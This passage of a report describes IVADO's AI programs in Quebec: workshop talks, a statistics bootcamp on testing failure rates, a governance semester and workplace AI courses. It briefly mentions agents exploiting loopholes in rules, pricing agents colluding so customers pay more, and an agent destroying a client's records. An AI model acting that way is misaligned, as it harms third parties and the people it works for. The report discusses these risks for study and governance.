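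In November, Reddy spoke about when a model acquires its values. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it in two more steps. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate sample answers, and in preference optimization it learns to give the kind of answer people rate more highly. Reddy showed that supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, although Zambrano reports that many attendees had expected preference optimization to matter most. If so, developers need to check the sample answers more carefully than the ratings. The finding may not apply to agents that go through much longer reinforcement learning.

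Other November speakers discussed how agents interact with people and with each other. Peter Henderson of Princeton asked how developers could write rules without loopholes for agents to exploit, drawing on how courts handle ambiguous laws. Gauthier Gidel and Aaron Courville of Université de Montréal presented ways to train agents to cooperate when each could gain by exploiting the other. Gidel's title also mentioned collusion, in which cooperation can harm third parties. For example, customers may pay more if two shops' pricing agents learn to cooperate. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech spoke about privacy, accountability and disinformation in a talk called "Human Extinction is Not the Worst that Could Happen".

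### The statistics bootcamp, May 2026

The semester *Statistical Foundations of AI* opened with a bootcamp from 4 to 8 May 2026 for statisticians who wanted a working knowledge of modern AI. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta organized it, and every place was taken. IVADO's *Bootcamp* notice lists six topics: alignment, deep learning, large language models, agents, causal reasoning and reinforcement learning.

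Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. The bootcamp treated it as a measurement problem, in which "safe", "helpful" and "non-toxic" become quantities to estimate and test. It listed four tools for this:

- **Hypothesis tests** check whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a claim, for example that a model gives harmful answers at least 1% of the time.
- **Risk bounds** set an upper limit on a failure rate, at a stated level of confidence.
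- **Abstention** means that a model declines to answer when it is unsure. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 79 of those errors are among the 300 answers it is least sure of, then withholding those 300 cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%. The cost is 221 correct answers.
- **Auditing with error control** limits false alarms. An auditor who runs 100 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five even if nothing is wrong.

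A risk bound is easy to work out by hand. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the bootcamp. A developer tries 300 independent test prompts on a chatbot and gets no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1%, this probability is 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher rate. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but cannot rule out a rate just under that. At a failure rate of 1%, a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day would give 10,000 harmful answers daily.

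If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. Agents make the problem worse because they act many times per task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, an agent has about a 40% chance of making at least one in 50 steps.

The bound also holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts but on 20% of prompts from people trying to trick it. A test with 300 ordinary prompts will show no failures about three times in four. If a tenth of real prompts are attempts to trick the chatbot, its true failure rate is about 2.1%, twice the supposed limit. Testing more ordinary prompts won't reveal this. Padding the test with rewordings doesn't help either, because 300 versions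 of the same 30 questions may provide little more information than 30 prompts, for which the limit is almost 10%.

Someone must also decide which answers count as harmful. At the agents workshop in November, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google pointed out that people from different cultures judge harm differently, and recommended recording these differences in the data. A developer could follow this advice by reporting a separate bound for each group of judges, since a single figure would not show where the groups disagree.

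IVADO made distribution shift, the gap between test conditions and real use, a theme of the following week's workshop on trustworthy AI. A workshop on uncertainty followed in June and a symposium on biomedical data in August.

### The governance semester, August to October 2026

The semester *The Governance of AI* had no bootcamp, so newcomers to the field had no introductory week. IVADO lists three workshops and two one-day conferences, which began in Montréal on 24 August and ended in Quebec City on 23 October. IVADO organized the semester with AISSAI, an AI centre of the French national research organization CNRS, and Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Université Laval, chaired the committee. IVADO provided simultaneous translation between French and English at the governance events, while the agents and statistics events were in English only.

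The first workshop asked who makes the rules for AI, how binding they are and what happens when several sets of rules apply at once. IVADO's *Governing AI* gives a subject for each of its four days:

1. Geopolitics, including China's strategy and a possible alliance of "middle powers"
2. Laws and other instruments made for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, and South Korea's AI Basic Act
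3. Other areas of law, including privacy, civil liability, intellectual property, public procurement and competition
4. International initiatives and companies' internal rules

The third day, perhaps the most useful, covered other areas that the organizers thought sometimes influence AI more than laws written for it. For instance, a city that buys software to screen benefit claims can demand an audit in the contract without waiting for a new law. If an AI agent destroys a client's records, the client will probably care more about liability law than about the AI Act.

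Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, who direct CIFAR's research program on AI safety, spoke on the last day. But none of the workshop's titles mentioned catastrophic risk or loss of control, the subject of Bengio's talk ten months earlier.

From 14 to 17 September, the second workshop compared four sectors, with a day for each, which IVADO's *Workshop* notice lists as media and information, the arts, justice and social services, and health. A conference the next day addressed how to find principles common to all four without neglecting what each one needs. This is difficult because a rule that a human must approve every decision may suit a court but would be impractical for a news site's recommendations.

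The third workshop, in Quebec City from 19 to 22 October, was about the values that AI systems carry. IVADO's program, *Putting AI to Work to Promote Certain Values*, listed a session by Alison Gillwald of the University of Cape Town on the uneven distribution of AI's harms and opportunities, and one by Antoine Henry of Université de Lille on a fairness score for systems that recommend cultural works. It also listed a talk by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne Université on whether agents are compatible with human oversight.

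Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill, chose the title "Why the Value-Alignment Approach is Misguided", which puts Maclure at odds with much of the agents and statistics semesters. A common objection to value alignment, which may not be Maclure's, is that people disagree about values, so aligning a system with "human values" in practice means aligning it with the values of whoever trains it. This is a good reason to be open about who chooses the values and to let others contest the choice, but a weaker reason to give up on alignment, because people who disagree about much else can still agree that an agent should not delete their files or deceive them.

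The closing conference on 23 October was to review the semester's work. By early December 2026, IVADO did not seem to have published its conclusions or any account of the workshops like those by Tur and Zambrano.

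## Courses for workers, managers and students

IVADO's workplace courses are for people who use AI in their jobs or decide whether their organization should use it. They take hours or days rather than weeks, and most spend a larger share of their time on responsible use than the deep learning schools did.

### Professional Practice in the AI Era

The course with the largest intended audience is *Professional Practice in the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Era*. IVADO (2026) launched it on 21 January with Tech3Lab, an HEC Montréal laboratory that studies how people experience technology. The federal Future Skills program funded the free online course. HEC Montréal's *Equipping professionals to handle artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Marion Korosec-Serfaty and Pierre-Majorique Léger as its scientific directors.

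It takes the form of a documentary series with more than 30 experts, in four parts:

1. Professional conduct and responsibility: what it means to be a professional in the age of AI, and how to keep one's own judgment
2. Understanding to make better choices: how AI models work, their biases and their limits
3. Using AI responsibly: bringing AI into one's practice while respecting ethics and professional rules
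4. Rethinking professional practices: the collective effects of AI and the future of the professions

Participants also answer questions about their own work and fill in a self-assessment, which gives them recommendations suited to their situation. They can work through the parts at their own pace.

IVADO says the course aims to strengthen professional judgment. The course does not recommend particular tools, which makes sense because professionals remain responsible for their work even as the tools change every few months. For example, a chatbot can cite a court ruling that does not exist. A lawyer who understands why this happens will check citations from any chatbot, while a lawyer who has only learned to use one product may not.

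The course's examples come from engineering, law, accounting and human resources, and the Quebec professional orders for all four fields are partners. An order licenses and disciplines the members of a profession, so its support matters more than an ordinary sponsor's. IVADO expects the partnership to reach "hundreds of thousands" of professionals, which describes the potential audience. It has not announced how many people have taken the course or whether the hours count toward the continuing education that many orders require.

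### Where the 6% figure comes from

IVADO had announced the project seven months before the launch, in *New AI Training Initiative for the Professional Community* (2025). To show that the need was urgent, it cited unnamed "recent studies" in which only 6% of business professionals felt "very comfortable" using AI in their work.

The figure almost certainly comes from the polling company Gallup. Den Houter's Gallup article, *AI in the Workplace*, gives the same percentage in the same words, and Workplace Insight (2025) repeated it on 27 May, three weeks before IVADO's announcement. But Gallup surveyed American employees in general, including factory and other front-line workers. Nearly seven in ten respondents never used AI in their job, and even among white-collar workers 54% never did. Much of the discomfort may therefore have come from people with no experience of AI at work.

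The figure is also out of date. It describes 2024, and in a later Gallup poll, which Tech.co's *Poll* reports, 9% were very comfortable.

Gallup asked how comfortable people felt, not what they could do. Comfort is a poor target for a course on judgment. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations may be very comfortable with it, and a good lesson on the limits of AI could well make some people less comfortable.

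### IA 360° and the Visées grant

IA 360° was a package of five workshops for companies and professionals who wanted practical skills. IVADO's *Artificial intelligence training course* gives the dates, all in early 2025:

| Date | Workshop |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Milestones of AI: yesterday, today and tomorrow |
| 11 February | Building a successful AI project |
| 20 February | Working more efficiently with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images |
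| 27 February | Environmental impacts of AI, and how to reduce them |
| 6 March | Legal issues, especially the grey areas |

Participants could also take IVADO's free French MOOC on AI ethics.

Judging by their titles, two of the five workshops (40%) were about responsible use. For anyone who also took the MOOC, it was three of six courses. IVADO does not give the courses' lengths, so the share of hours may differ, but 40% is far more than the 11% that ethics received at the Vancouver deep learning school.

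The workshop on law would have been better earlier in the program, because the law can change a project's design. It came more than three weeks after participants learned to build a project. In Quebec, for instance, a business must tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means. A company that learns this after building a system to screen customers may have to redo part of it.

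Companies could get up to $8,000 towards the training through Visées, a program run by Montréal's board of trade and Quebec's federation of chambers of commerce. The money came from the federal government and Upskill Canada, a national training initiative. Two people from the same organization had to take part, with their employer's support. The company then applied online and had to meet Visées's criteria.

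If $8,000 was the limit for each company, that was at most $4,000 a person. The conditions make some sense, because two colleagues with a manager's backing are more likely to change how a company works than one enthusiastic employee. But they excluded the self-employed and workers whose employers had no interest in AI. These people probably had the fewest other ways to pay.

### Choosing projects and advising companies

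In IVADO's *Atelier*, a workshop on adopting AI, participants consider the risks of projects while deciding which to pursue. The workshop is for team leaders, product managers and specialists in areas such as human resources, marketing and sales. One session surveys AI methods, applications and tools. In the other, participants evaluate possible projects for their own organization, using a framework IVADO created to weigh opportunities against risks.

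A human resources team that wants software to sort job applications, for example, could compare the hours saved with the harm of rejecting good candidates. It might decide to use AI only for scheduling interviews. Making that decision before buying any software costs less than making it afterwards.

IVADO has also trained people who advise companies. In September 2024, IVADO (2024) announced an AI module with the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, exclusively for the council's network of nearly 500 certified innovation advisors. These advisors help businesses in every sector and region develop new projects, so the module can influence many more companies than IVADO could teach directly, and any gap in it can affect those companies too. The announcement covered bringing AI into innovation projects and staying competitive, but not ethics or risk.

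### Certifying AI project managers

In February 2025, IVADO (2025) launched what it called Canada's first professional certification in AI project management. Its partners were Université de Montréal's continuing education faculty and TECHNOCompétences, which works on training and employment in Quebec's technology sector. The certification is for people who already manage AI projects and want proof of their skills. Candidates take an online evaluation in French or English, and a higher education institution issues the certificate.

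This makes it unusual among IVADO's programs, most of which record at most that someone attended or finished. However, the announcement gives no price or entry requirements and doesn't specify whether the evaluation is an exam, an interview or a review of past work. It also doesn't mention ethics, so an employer can't tell whether a certified manager had to show any ability to recognize or stop a harmful project.

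In June 2026, IVADO (2026) announced a partnership with the Montréal chapter of the Project Management Institute (PMI), an international professional association, to promote another certification, PMI-CPMAI, in Quebec. IVADO helps PMI-Montréal write training materials that supplement the official ones. The partners scheduled two-day sessions in French for June and October and planned an English version for the fall. They listed responsible use of AI among the goals.

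PMI requires holders of this certificate to complete 30 hours of professional development every three years, which can include courses, teaching, volunteering or reading. Ten hours a year is not much in a field where what a manager learned about AI agents in 2024 is already of little use.

IVADO did not explain how the partnership would affect its own certification, which competes with PMI's for the same people. Most employers outside Quebec are more likely to recognize PMI's certification.

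### AI Perspective, for students in any field

AI Perspective (*Perspective IA* in French) is a free program of short workshops for students at IVADO's five partner universities. Students in any subject and at any level can attend, online or in some cases in person, and can also apply to teach. The workshops carry no university credit. Polytechnique Montréal's *Programme de formations Perspective IA* lists five dates for the first season, from 16 May to 6 June 2025.

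The latest workshops with known dates took place on three Fridays in February 2026, from 4 to 6 pm. IVADO lists their subjects as thoughtful and ethical use of AI, sharing and protecting data, and building a neural network in two hours. Polytechnique students prepared all three in French, though the program also accepts workshops in English.

Ethics therefore took up two of the six hours, and data security, which is also part of responsible use, took up another two. Two hours is enough to learn why nobody should paste patients' records into a public chatbot, but too short to cover the fairness criteria in IVADO's bias MOOC, which would be a natural next step for a student who wants more. IVADO also wants the program to connect AI with other subjects, such as chemistry and economics, but none of the February titles did so.

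### Which courses are still open

IVADO's catalogue includes courses that people can no longer take. In March 2026, it still advertised IA 360°, a year after the program's last workshop, and a $50 program for students in the humanities, social sciences and health, which had a registration deadline of 28 February 2025.

Other organizations' lists can be just as outdated. In June 2023, Scale AI's *Training programs* (2023), a list of publicly funded courses, still included the sixth IVADO/Mila Deep Learning School, which had ended two years earlier. The list's 10 other IVADO programs covered subjects such as data visualization, finance and language processing, and none had ethics, law or bias in its title. The newer workplace courses are therefore a change of direction.

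| Program | Cost to participants | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional Practice in the AI Era | Free | Launched online in January 2026, with no announced end date |
| IA 360° | Partly covered by a grant | Last known workshop in March 2025 |
| Adoption and Innovation workshop | Not listed | No current dates |
| Innovation advisors' module | Not listed | Only for the council's network; current status unclear |
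| IVADO's project manager certification | Not listed | Unclear since the agreement with PMI |
| PMI-CPMAI training | Not listed | French sessions scheduled for June and October 2026 |
| AI Perspective | Free | More workshops promised for autumn 2026, without dates |

### How many people IVADO has trained

IVADO does not seem to publish a total for all its programs. The web page for its *Rapport d'activités 2022-2023* (2023) gives no figures. The most detailed numbers are for an earlier project for mid-career professionals and managers, which the Future Skills Centre's *From Data to Decision* describes. The centre, which distributes money from the federal Future Skills program, funded both this project and Professional Practice in the AI Era.

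IVADO and Université de Montréal used that money to produce nine MOOCs, each taking 12 to 25 hours, and an online tool that let people assess their own level and choose a course. The pandemic and a shortage of experts with time to design courses delayed the work, and the partner for the diagnostic tool left midway through the project.

The project trained more than 3,000 people, three times its target of 1,000. Just over a quarter were women, and 12% had no education beyond secondary school. The project was meant to improve the skills of people working in Canada, which paid for it, but nearly 60% of participants were abroad. The centre reports that this was almost three times the number in Canada. Participants in Canada therefore made up a little over 20% of the total, or perhaps 650 people, well short of 1,000. The location of the other 20% or so is presumably unknown.

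The public contribution was $1,054,567, according to the Future Skills Centre's *De la donnée à la décision* (2024). That is about $350 for each person trained, or $1,600 if only those in Canada are counted. Neither figure is outrageous, given that HEC Montréal's *Strengthen your professional development* lists a single day online on the ethics and law of AI at $1,195. A MOOC costs very little to keep open once it exists, so the cost per person should have fallen since, provided the courses have not become too old to be worth taking.

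These figures measure attendance rather than tested skill, and even "trained" is vague, because the centre uses it interchangeably with "participated" and gives no completion rate. It also reports no satisfaction scores, although analyzing data and feedback was one of the project's four objectives. People who completed a course could earn a certificate, and the long-term goal was to train and certify 2,000 people a year, but the centre does not say how many earned certificates.

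Of the people who used the diagnostic tool, 66% had a low awareness of AI. This surprised the organizers, who had expected mid-career professionals to know more. IVADO could have measured progress, at least roughly, by asking the same people to use the tool again after a course.

### The case for public money

The main argument for subsidizing these courses is that many people already use AI at work without having learned how. In a Statistics Canada survey that ran from September 2024 to July 2025, 22.1% of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous 12 months. In a Future Skills Centre survey, nearly three in ten employed Canadians used AI tools at work, and 44% of those users, or roughly one employed person in eight, had no formal training.

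Employers have a reason to spend too little on general AI training. General knowledge of AI is as useful to a competitor as to the company that paid for it, so an employer may prefer to train staff on its own systems or wait for someone else to pay. *From Data to Decision* cites a survey in which 43% of workers had received no skills training in the past year. The training that employers did pay for was mostly on health and safety. Employers also can't charge clients and the public for the benefit they get when an accountant or engineer knows when to distrust an AI's answer.

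Managers may not notice gaps in AI training. According to KPMG (2025), 82% of Canadian business decision-makers said their organization provided training in generative AI, but only 48% of employees thought their employer's AI training was sufficient. KPMG also cites its research with the University of Melbourne, in which Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy.

This is a good case for free basic courses, especially for small firms and the self-employed. It is weaker for grants like Visées, since some companies that received them would probably have paid for the training anyway. In both cases, the argument depends on the courses working.

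### Whether short courses change what people do

There is little evidence that AI courses lead people to use AI at work. In KPMG's *Canadians call for clear AI policies as adoption grows* (2025), 36% of respondents said they had received AI training for their role but had not started using AI because they were too busy or overwhelmed to adopt new ways of working. 37% said they had started after training and then stopped for the same reason. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 73% who used generative AI at least a few times a week, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, they suggest that the obstacle is often a lack of time, which another course would not fix.

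Gallup's results look more encouraging, but they measure expectations. Employees who had taken required training were 89% more likely than untrained ones to expect AI to have an extremely positive effect on their productivity. Companies that require training probably also differ in other ways, such as having better tools or clearer plans. Professional Practice in the AI Era is meant to make people more careful, and enthusiasm could be a sign of less care.

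No published study seems to have tested whether any of IVADO's short courses changed participants' work. Their funder, the Future Skills Centre, could ask for one. It promises "rigorous evaluation" of its pilot projects (Future Skills Centre, 2025). In its evaluation of ADaPT, another skills program, the Future Skills Centre (2025) assesses satisfaction, skills and job-market results separately. It also estimates a local average treatment effect, meaning the effect on people who took part because they had the chance to and otherwise would not have. This accounts for keen people being more likely both to sign up and to do well.

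A similar test of Professional Practice in the AI Era would be fairly cheap. The researchers could take 400 accountants who want the course and randomly choose half to start now and half to wait three months. Before the second group starts, everyone would review the same AI-written report, which would contain several planted errors and a client's confidential data. If the trained group caught more errors and was less likely to paste the data into a public chatbot, the course would have improved judgment under test conditions. To find out whether the habit lasts, the researchers would have to repeat the exercise some months later without telling anyone what it was for. Tech3Lab specializes in measuring how people behave with technology, so it would be well placed to run the test.
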